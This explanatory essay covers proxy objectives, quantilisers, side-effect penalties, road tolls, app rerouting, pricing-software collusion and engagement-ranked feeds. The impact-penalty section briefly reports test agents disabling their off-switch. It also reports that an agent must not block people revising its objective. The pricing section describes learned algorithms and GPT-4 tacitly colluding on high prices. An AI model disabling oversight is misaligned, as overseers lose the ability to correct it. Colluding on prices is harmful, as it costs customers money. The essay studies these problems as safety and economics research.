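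These results show what can happen. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also proves, for worlds that vary continuously, that a proxy can pass any test of average agreement with human values, however strict, and still be highest in the worst state. The proof adds a spike to the human values at the worst state, so thin that a test on sampled states will almost always miss it. But the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce such a spike, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that pass a strict test should be well aligned. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also found that some faulty objectives did no damage in simulations.

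### When a proxy stays safe

A proxy can protect things it doesn't mention if they rise and fall with it. The proof about floors assumes that the system can lower diversity and use the freed room to raise revenue. If a dull feed drives users away, that swap stops raising revenue before diversity reaches zero. Similarly, worn brakes on the delivery firm's vans cause breakdowns, which use up van minutes, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will limit brake wear even though its objective doesn't include it. The safety of the children on the school street isn't tied to van minutes in this way, so the objective doesn't protect it.

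Moderate optimisation is often safe too. Stopping the feed anywhere up to (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves utility no lower than it was at the start. Neth suggests stopping as soon as utility starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may show up late and utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster.

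A *quantiliser* is designed to limit how hard it optimises. It chooses at random from, say, the top 10% of actions ranked by the proxy, so it seldom takes the most extreme one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends research on such designs, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimising power among the main responses to misspecified objectives.

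Designers can also set minimum levels for things the objective leaves out, whereas a tax puts a price on an uncounted cost. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes replacing the single proxy with a family of them, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss. If the feed's designer requires at least 4 each of diversity and well-being, then maximising revenue and quality gives about 5.8 each of revenue and quality and 4 each of diversity and well-being, with a utility of 19.7. Even rough minimums recover nearly all of the lost utility. But the designer now has to measure diversity and well-being, and Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

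### Revising the proxy at intervals

The feed's designer chose a good proxy and kept it too long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses up:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the feed this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7) it is 0.5 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy includes the right pair. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it is the same for all four. Beyond that point diversity and well-being matter more, and the designer should either switch to optimising them or stop optimising.

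In the interactive version of the model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or turns the machine off. Inspection alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because the worst possible machine could destroy a great deal of diversity for a minute gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe response to such a machine is to turn it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes an *efficient* machine, which uses everything it frees by lowering unmentioned attributes to raise the proxy. If the proxy mentions the J most sensitive attributes, any small enough step by an efficient machine that raises the proxy also raises utility. If the person checks often enough and updates the proxy each time, utility will keep rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

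Reaching the best state also requires assuming that unmentioned attributes do not change between checks. The person then has the machine trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading well-being for quality then gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

Neth objects that this requires the knowledge people lacked when they chose to use a proxy. To find the sensitivities, they would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and hold constant things they can't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that both assumptions are hard to put into practice. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy over time can prevent failure. The cruder rule of stopping when things get worse requires much less information but guarantees less, since utility may fall from the first step. With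 either method, the machine must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

### Penalising impact

Revising a proxy doesn't help if the machine has already broken something that nobody can replace. A different approach is to charge the machine for changing the world, without listing every change that would be bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the machine's total reward as

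r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the charge. A well-chosen β stops a robot from walking through a vase to save a few seconds but still lets it break eggs for an omelette.

For d they propose *relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the machine can get from state x to state y, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. Then

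d(s; s′) = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the machine can still return to the baseline, reaches its maximum with the first vase, so breaking the other 99 adds no further penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary aims besides the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the machine could collect for aim i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The machine's reward becomes

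R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary aims, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut that breaks a vase gains 0.1 on the task but cuts the value of one auxiliary aim from 10 to 4. The penalty is λ × 6/30, where 6 is the change in value and 30 is the total value if the robot does nothing. If λ is 0.67, the penalty is 0.13, which exceeds the gain, so the robot goes round the vase. The penalty falls to 0.08 if λ is 0.4, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase.

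The auxiliary aims don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They reason that a broken machine or a blocked doorway hinders nearly any aim, including the right one, which nobody has written down yet.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a machine that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. In one set of tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the machine disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses, but not under penalties that counted any change. However, penalising gains also discourages improvements people would welcome.

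Much of the debate about these penalties concerns the baseline.

| Baseline | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the machine started | The machine takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it, because eating is irreversible |
| The world if the machine had never acted | The machine earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back to be broken |
| The world if the machine had skipped only its latest action | On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, so spilling coffee in it costs nothing extra |

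Both research teams prefer the last of these. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, it avoided the faults with the sushi and the vase. It has trouble with delayed effects, because a vase placed on a belt is still intact one step later. The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method failed their off-switch test for this reason, so they simulate several steps ahead. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that one is hard to define for every task.

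Another objection is that exact relative reachability takes too much computation. It compares every pair of states, about a million pairs for a world with 1,000 states, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is impractical beyond small grid worlds. They suggest using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility needs only a few aims, but the machine has to learn how well it could pursue each of them. Someone also has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues advise lowering it gradually until the machine does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that this gives no guarantee about how often things go wrong. Its method replaces the Q-values with other scoring functions and adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

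Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on small grids, not in products, and the delivery planner shows why using them in a product is hard. Doing nothing is a poor standard for harmlessness here, because the vans would stay in the depot and customers would get no parcels. The penalties also measure what the *machine* can still do. Sending thirty vans a day past a school doesn't reduce the planner's ability to send vans anywhere, so the penalties might not reflect the noise and danger at all unless someone chose an auxiliary aim that involved them. Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit penalties can be enough for a machine with a narrow range of tasks. For the school street, a ban during school hours is easier and more reliable, once somebody has noticed the problem.

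## Costs to people outside the system: traffic and prices

In economics, the *private cost* of a decision is the cost to the person or firm making it, and the *social cost* is the private cost plus the cost to everyone else. For the delivery firm, van minutes are part of the private cost, while the noise and danger outside the school count only towards the social cost.

Some of the extra burden from a navigation app falls on other users, who wait in a queue that each new driver lengthens. They can complain to the provider or delete the app. People who live along a shortcut may never have installed it, so they can't opt out by deleting it. The rest falls on the general public, which breathes the exhaust and pays for road repairs but would struggle to trace either to an app.

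### Pigou's two roads

Pigou used a choice between two roads to show how private and social cost diverge. In the usual modern version, everyone drives from the same place to the same destination. A wide road always takes an hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it never takes longer than the wide one. Each driver therefore picks the narrow road, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

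If only a share x takes the narrow road, the average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x = ½. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour. Nobody arrives later than before, but no driver on the narrow road has a reason to move to the wide one.

A toll can supply the reason. Let c(x) be the travel time on a road. Together, its drivers spend x·c(x) hours on it, and a little more traffic raises that total at the rate

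c(x) + x·c′(x).

The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver already takes into account. The second is the delay that driver causes everyone else on the road, and the toll should equal it. On the narrow road c′(x) = 1, so the toll at the best split is worth half an hour of a driver's time. With the toll, a driver compares x + ½ with 1, and traffic settles at x = ½.

Drivers on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour, so they are no better off than before. The whole gain goes to the toll collector, and drivers benefit only if the collector returns the money or spends it on something they value.

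The gain is larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. Road engineers often assume that delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, drivers who choose their own routes still average an hour, but the best split averages 0.47 hours.

The toll x·c′(x) covers only the delay to other drivers, and traffic researchers often count only delay too. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), for instance, models a stretch of road where some cars join while others leave, and defines social cost as the total delay of all vehicles. Drivers who chose lanes selfishly never achieved the lowest total delay. But a planner that did achieve it could still send vans past a school, because total delay leaves out the effects on people who aren't on the road.

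Anyone who changes a road also has to predict how drivers will respond. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes an engineer who divides green time between two roads so that both are equally close to capacity. Drivers move to the road with more green time, the engineer retimes the signals to match, and more drivers move. Like the lender's forecasts, each new setting fits the records that the previous one produced. The journey takes 2.1 minutes at first, 3.1 after five retimings and 16.6 after twenty.

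### Shortcuts through residential streets

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off jammed highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until some residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The town closed dozens of streets to through traffic at rush hour in early 2018, but a state judge struck down the ban that summer. According to an opinion column, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026), Los Angeles made Baxter Street, a steep shortcut, one-way. Measures like these protect one street but may just move the traffic to another.

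Researchers disagree about whether navigation apps spread traffic out or concentrate it. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, argues that apps spread congestion through the road network. But *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found in simulations of three cities that when many drivers follow an app's advice, traffic and emissions concentrate on fewer roads. Both can be right, because Cabannes compares traffic with apps to traffic before them, when fewer drivers knew the back streets, while the simulations compare drivers who follow the advice with drivers who don't.

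Extra routes through a village can help the people who live there. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated one evening's traffic in Schattdorf, a Swiss village, and estimated the nitrogen dioxide reaching its homes. Without rerouting, the highest levels were clustered in streets in the south-west. When 5% of vehicles were free to switch routes every six minutes, most of that cluster disappeared, and raising the share to 15% made little further difference. Carbon monoxide levels hardly changed. The results come from a single run, and the researchers chose Schattdorf because it has several parallel routes. A village with one main road would benefit little. Cleaner air also wouldn't make streets safer to cross.

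### A toll that no driver paid

*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) estimates that drivers as a group would save a good deal of time even if a central routing system gave only moderate weight to the common good. Google has since tried something similar on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. The researchers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and added a penalty to them in Google Maps' route comparisons. The penalty worked like Pigou's toll, except that drivers didn't pay it.

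The whole city got altered routing on some days and normal routing on others, so the comparison could include benefits to drivers who didn't use the app. Under 2% of observed trips got a different recommendation. Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

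Rerouted drivers lost about 30 seconds compared with the fastest route, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). If 2% of drivers lose 30 seconds each, the average loss is 0.6 seconds per trip. A driver who spent 20 minutes entirely on affected roads would gain about 4 seconds from a 0.35% rise in speed. Real trips also use other roads, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the detours were worthwhile for drivers as a group. Results varied, and speeds on the chosen roads in Los Angeles rose by 4.6%. Google's figure for carbon savings, over a thousand tonnes per city per year, is calculated, not measured, as iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out.

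The effect might also fade, because faster roads attract more traffic. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, told reporters that the team had kept its changes small partly for this reason.

Smith objects that drivers never agreed to take slower routes for other people's benefit. They could ignore the advice, but they probably assumed it was meant to save them time. According to unwire.hk, Google hasn't said whether it told the cities about the rerouting. It chose detours on similar kinds of road, which should have kept most highway traffic out of residential streets. But Arora and Kreidieh report only travel times, speeds and estimated emissions, which don't show whether a street became noisier or more dangerous.

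California has chosen to study how navigation apps affect local roads before regulating them. The first version of its bill AB 2015 would have let local authorities ban apps from routing drivers through "slow streets", where a city gives priority to walking and cycling (LegiList, 2026). By April, the bill only required a study. Governor Newsom signed it on 14 September 2026, and the state transport department has until 1 January 2029 to report on one region (El Comercio, *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*). The department must examine traffic displaced onto local roads, wear on pavements, crashes and near misses, and delays to emergency vehicles. El Comercio's list of topics doesn't include noise or air quality.

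### How profit-maximising software can keep prices high

Pricing software serves sellers, and customers are outside its objective. Here, counting the costs to other *users* of the software can make things worse.

Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. On any single day, the low price pays better whatever the rival does. But suppose each station responds to a price cut by charging the low price for good. If a station values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, undercutting pays only when

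15 + 6δ/(1 − δ) > 10/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is below 5/9. For prices that change daily, δ is close to 1, so both stations keep the high price without exchanging a word. Each is maximising its own profit, as its owner intended.

A price cut also costs the rival station 8. If we charged each station for that loss, as the toll charges drivers for the delay they cause, neither would ever cut its price. The charge would hurt customers because it counts the rival's loss but not the customers' gain from lower prices. Economists mostly treat the higher price as a transfer from customers to sellers, and count the purchases that people no longer make as the social loss, but a customer who still has to buy petrol may care more about the transfer.

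Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would learn such behaviour unprompted. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Their programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous round. The researchers scored the results by

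Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopolist. In the main experiment with two sellers, Δ was about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels over the next few rounds, which showed that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

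However, they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it. A shop that changed its prices daily would need centuries, and critics have questioned whether Q-learning could collude in a real market, where costs and rivals change in the meantime. Language models start with far more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, a 2023 model, set prices in a similar simulated market. Its prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. None of the instructions mentioned collusion, but small changes to them affected how high prices went.

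The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The rise was 28% in an early version of the paper. It took about a year to appear, which would be consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

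### Does the software just read demand better?

Pricing software raised margins at German stations with a competitor nearby, but not at those without one. Sellers say that the software responds to supply and demand faster than a manager can, and lowers prices as readily as it raises them. This doesn't fully explain the higher margins, because faster responses should have raised margins at stations without a nearby competitor too.

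The evidence on rents gives the defence more support. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) compared American apartment buildings with and without such software. Buildings that used it raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in slumps, as its sellers claim. But rents were also higher where more landlords used it, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month per flat. That estimate depends on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed. The two findings are compatible, so the rent cuts in slumps don't refute the evidence of coordination.

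RealPage, the American company whose rent-setting software caused the most controversy, collected private data from competing landlords. After a 2022 ProPublica investigation, the US Justice Department sued the company and several large landlords. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the government also alleged that some features limited rent decreases. If that is right, the defence that the software only followed demand fails, because such software would let rents fall when demand fell.

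RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine to the federal government. It agreed to stop using rivals' private data to calculate current rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. ProPublica reports that it must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, under a court-appointed monitor. The software may no longer accept its own recommendations automatically unless a landlord chooses that setting, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. The court approved the deal in May 2026, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary.

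The Real Deal (2025) reported that a class-action settlement with 27 landlords and property managers was worth an estimated $141 million, and Greystar, a large property manager, agreed to pay nine states another $7 million. Even so, the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as before.

The settlement changed the software's inputs and parts of its decision rule but left landlords free to maximise profit. That may be enough if shared private data caused the problem. The same changes wouldn't have stopped the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which used only one another's past prices.

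New laws mostly leave the same gap. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents by combining data from several owners. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in any industry. It forbids using a shared algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to avoid a price war without an agreement or a common supplier.

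### Adding outsiders to the objective

Pigou's toll needed no judgement about values, because the drivers' gains and losses were both in hours. The noise outside a school isn't measured in van minutes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose a more general way to bring such effects into an objective. They replace the system's original cost with

f(x) = f_int(x) + γ·E⁻(x) − δ·E⁺(x).

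Here x is the decision, such as a set of routes, and f_int is its cost to the people whose goals the system already serves. E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to others, and γ and δ are their weights.

An analyst starts from the original objective, lists everyone it affects, and works out why it omits some of them. The analyst then chooses how to measure the effects, looks for feedback between them, and decides at which of four levels to address them. The last column applies the levels to the delivery firm.

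| Level | What happens there | On the school street |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The system minimises its own cost plus weighted outside effects | The planner adds γ minutes for each van that passes the school |
| Regulatory | Authorities set limits, taxes and subsidies | The city charges vans or bans them during school hours |
| Supervisory | Staff monitor results and adjust the weights | Someone counts the vans each week and raises γ if the number grows |
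| Strategic | Planners revise long-term goals, including those of outsiders | The firm and the parents discuss whether vans should use the area at all |

Nokhiz and colleagues assign harm from ignorance to the supervisory level, harm from mistaken assumptions to the regulatory level and harm from short-term thinking to the strategic level. They support this with three examples worked out on paper, so there is no evidence yet that the framework improves a deployed system.

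The outcome on the school street depends heavily on the choice of weights. Each van saves four minutes by using the street, so all thirty keep using it if γ is 3 and none do if γ is 5. Nokhiz and colleagues say that such choices depend on context. They ask how anyone should weigh an hour's delay in building a road against the displacement of a household. They don't claim to resolve this conflict, but they aim to make sure that someone considers it.

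Including outsiders in the formula is useful, but whoever sets the weights can still make it serve the firm. In one of the paper's examples, a company assigns its staff separate times to visit the water cooler, which cuts queues but also conversation. The paper treats the employees as outsiders because the objective ignored their goals, and it adds the costs and benefits of each pair's conversations. But it values a conversation mainly by what it contributes to productivity, so an employee's wish for company hardly counts unless it produces ideas, although the paper does suggest using satisfaction surveys to adjust the numbers later.

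The same harm can also be counted twice, because the formula at the regulatory level adds a tax to an objective that already contains γ·E⁻. If the firm sets γ at five minutes and the city then imposes a charge worth five minutes, the planner will choose a nine-minute detour to avoid a harm that the firm and the city each value at five minutes.

When people can't agree on a price for a harm, a limit on it may work better. For hiring software, Nokhiz and colleagues require every group's hiring rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, a threshold from an American guideline. This avoids putting a price on unfairness, but choosing 80% is still a judgement.

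Another option is to calculate the price at which the decision would change. The school street saves the firm 4 × 30 = 120 van minutes a day, or £72 if a van minute costs 60 pence. The city then only has to judge whether the children's safety and the neighbours' quiet are worth more than £72 a day. People who disagree widely about the exact figure may still agree on that. If they don't, the calculation doesn't show whose answer should count, and the firm and the parents both have a stake in the result.

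## Engagement as a stand-in for what people value in a feed

Nearly every driver wants a shorter trip, and a route planner can measure that in minutes. There is no comparable unit for what a person wants from a social media feed. Platforms do record what users do, such as which posts they like, answer, share or linger on. This activity is called *engagement*, and most large feeds rank posts mainly by predicting it. Because engagement is a stand-in for what users want, a feed can fail its users as well as people outside the platform.

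Ranking by engagement is based on the assumption that people act on posts they find worthwhile. If so, a post like those a person has acted on before is probably worth showing to that person. The weakness in this inference is that the records don't include people's reasons for acting.

Suppose Maya likes 20 of every 100 gardening posts she sees and never replies to them. She likes none of the posts by a politician she can't stand, but she sends angry replies to 5 in every 100. If the platform counts a reply as ten likes, as X did in August 2026, the gardening posts score 20 points per hundred and the politician's posts score 50. The gardening posts would score higher only if a reply counted for less than four likes. The feed therefore shows her more of the politician's posts, she sends more angry replies, and those replies go into the data that the platform uses to predict what she will do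 next.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes the same point in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). He says people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and platforms treat both as a wish for more. Maya could press a "show less" button, but she wants to answer the man. Few people use such buttons or fill in surveys, which makes these signals harder to predict than clicks (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

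### Do people want what they click on?

Economists usually trust what people do (their *revealed preferences*) more than what they say they want (their *stated preferences*). Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Maya might ask for gardening tips because that sounds better than admitting she enjoys arguments. If so, a platform that followed her answer instead of her behaviour would be replacing her taste with a more respectable one. Twitter's internal experiments also found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with a *chronological* feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow.

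Critics reply that behaviour mixes considered wishes with impulse. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues argue that people tend to notice prestigious, moral and emotional information and anything about their own group, and that a system built to capture attention will exploit this. Agan and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when algorithms learn from quick or passive actions, such as lingering on a post, because people do these with little thought.

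Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. To discourage flattering answers, the researchers asked them to build a feed for an invented person. The participants favoured accuracy and diversity, but also kept posts that were entertaining or relevant to that person. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between words and behaviour, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Choosing for somebody else also introduces bias, since people may recommend news they wouldn't read themselves.

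The two sides are closer than they look, because behaviour includes more than clicks. It also includes following an account, which usually takes more thought than replying, and still using the platform months later. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If that is right, even someone who distrusts surveys has a reason to use them. This doesn't settle the dispute, since the same kind of evidence favoured Twitter's engagement ranking over a chronological feed.

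### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Angry posts may get more engagement simply because people choose to follow angry accounts. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that recommendations were leading them there.

Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate these explanations, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and their own reaction, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also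 rated the tweet's leaning and hostility and how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Engagement feed minus chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
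| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Tweets in the engagement feed also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the political side their author opposed, whether that was the reader's own side or the other one. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed the same pattern.

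The last row of the table matters most to the dispute, because people should prefer the tweets that engagement selects if engagement is a good guide to what they want. Across all topics they did prefer those tweets, very slightly, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The engagement feed also made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as a little happier. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce the unpleasant emotions, reasoning that a platform's owners want people to come back.

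The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. People often follow accounts because an algorithm once showed them a post, so their follow lists partly reflect how it ranked posts in the past. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people may react differently to tweets when rating twenty in a row than when scrolling past them.

### What happens if people choose the tweets

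Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The third feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed.

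However, hostility fell mostly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include four by Republicans attacking Democrats and four by Democrats attacking Republicans. If she rejects the first four and accepts the others, her new feed contains half as much hostility, but she still sees every attack on Republicans. In the actual data, the new feed also showed fewer tweets from the other side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with the engagement feed.

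This is a problem for anyone who hopes that asking people what they want will fix the feed. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, which suggested that the preference for one's own group was mostly impulsive. In politics, that preference may be partly deliberate. If so, a feed can give readers what they want on reflection and still encourage contempt for people outside their political group, an externality that isn't measured by engagement or the survey.

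When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and did not show readers more tweets from their own political side. All of this was exploratory, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts by political opponents that readers might welcome.

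### Which behaviour misleads the feed?

Milli and colleagues compared surveys with overall engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at likes, reposts and replies separately. This is the study of 715 American X users that led one of its authors to suspect the heavy weight on replies.

The participants, recruited in September and October 2024, answered questions about 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model fine-tuned on people's judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. Comparing each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds then showed which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted.

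For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values twice, first by their importance to that person and then by how much the algorithm promoted them. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers did the same for the posts people followed and the posts they engaged with.

| Own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
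|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. For promoted posts, the average was −0.15, a weak relationship. People had therefore chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, and the algorithm picked posts from those accounts that matched less well. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

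Likes and reposts were reasonable guides to people's values, but replies were almost no guide at all. The paper doesn't show that users are more likely to engage in general with content they disagree with, although Stanford HAI's summary says they are. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's ranking weighted them far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them.

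The evidence for that loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, only about 65 of them (6.8%) replies, and didn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies. The party difference also has another possible explanation. The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about security, tradition and conforming to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others. Posts with values closer to those of Republicans also drew more engagement across the platform. Democrats might therefore get a poorly matched feed even if they never argued with anyone. Epstein told 404 Media that he couldn't yet say which explanation was right (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

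Nikita Bier, the former X executive who blamed the reply predictor, says that boosting predicted replies to friends' posts cut "ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger) by an order of magnitude. No outside measurement has confirmed this. The idea is sensible because a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly, but Facebook's experience is a reason to check whether it worked.

### Facebook's reward for conversation

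In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. The goal was therefore more considered than simply increasing use, but the ranking still had to be based on something measurable.

The Wall Street Journal described the scoring in 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how the people involved were connected. So a comment in a family quarrel or a political argument could earn as many points as one congratulating a new parent.

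Facebook's researchers found that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting to it. One party in Poland estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. The company had replaced one proxy with another that looked closer to the goal, and people who wanted attention had learned how to score well on the new one.

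Facebook later reversed parts of the change. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had lowered the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. In August 2021, Facebook said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. These steps reduced the reward for provoking people, but they didn't give Facebook a way to recognise a meaningful conversation.

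### Letting users set the weights

Another approach is to rank posts by the values they express. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system around the same 19 values. A language model labels the values in each post, and the user gives each value a weight. In the simplest version, the system multiplies each label by its weight and adds up the results, much as X's ranker does with predicted likes and replies.

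If Maya gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1, a post that scores 1 on caring and 0 on dominance gets 2 points, and a post that scores 0 on caring and 3 on dominance gets −3. The feed ranks posts by these points, so her angry replies no longer affect the order.

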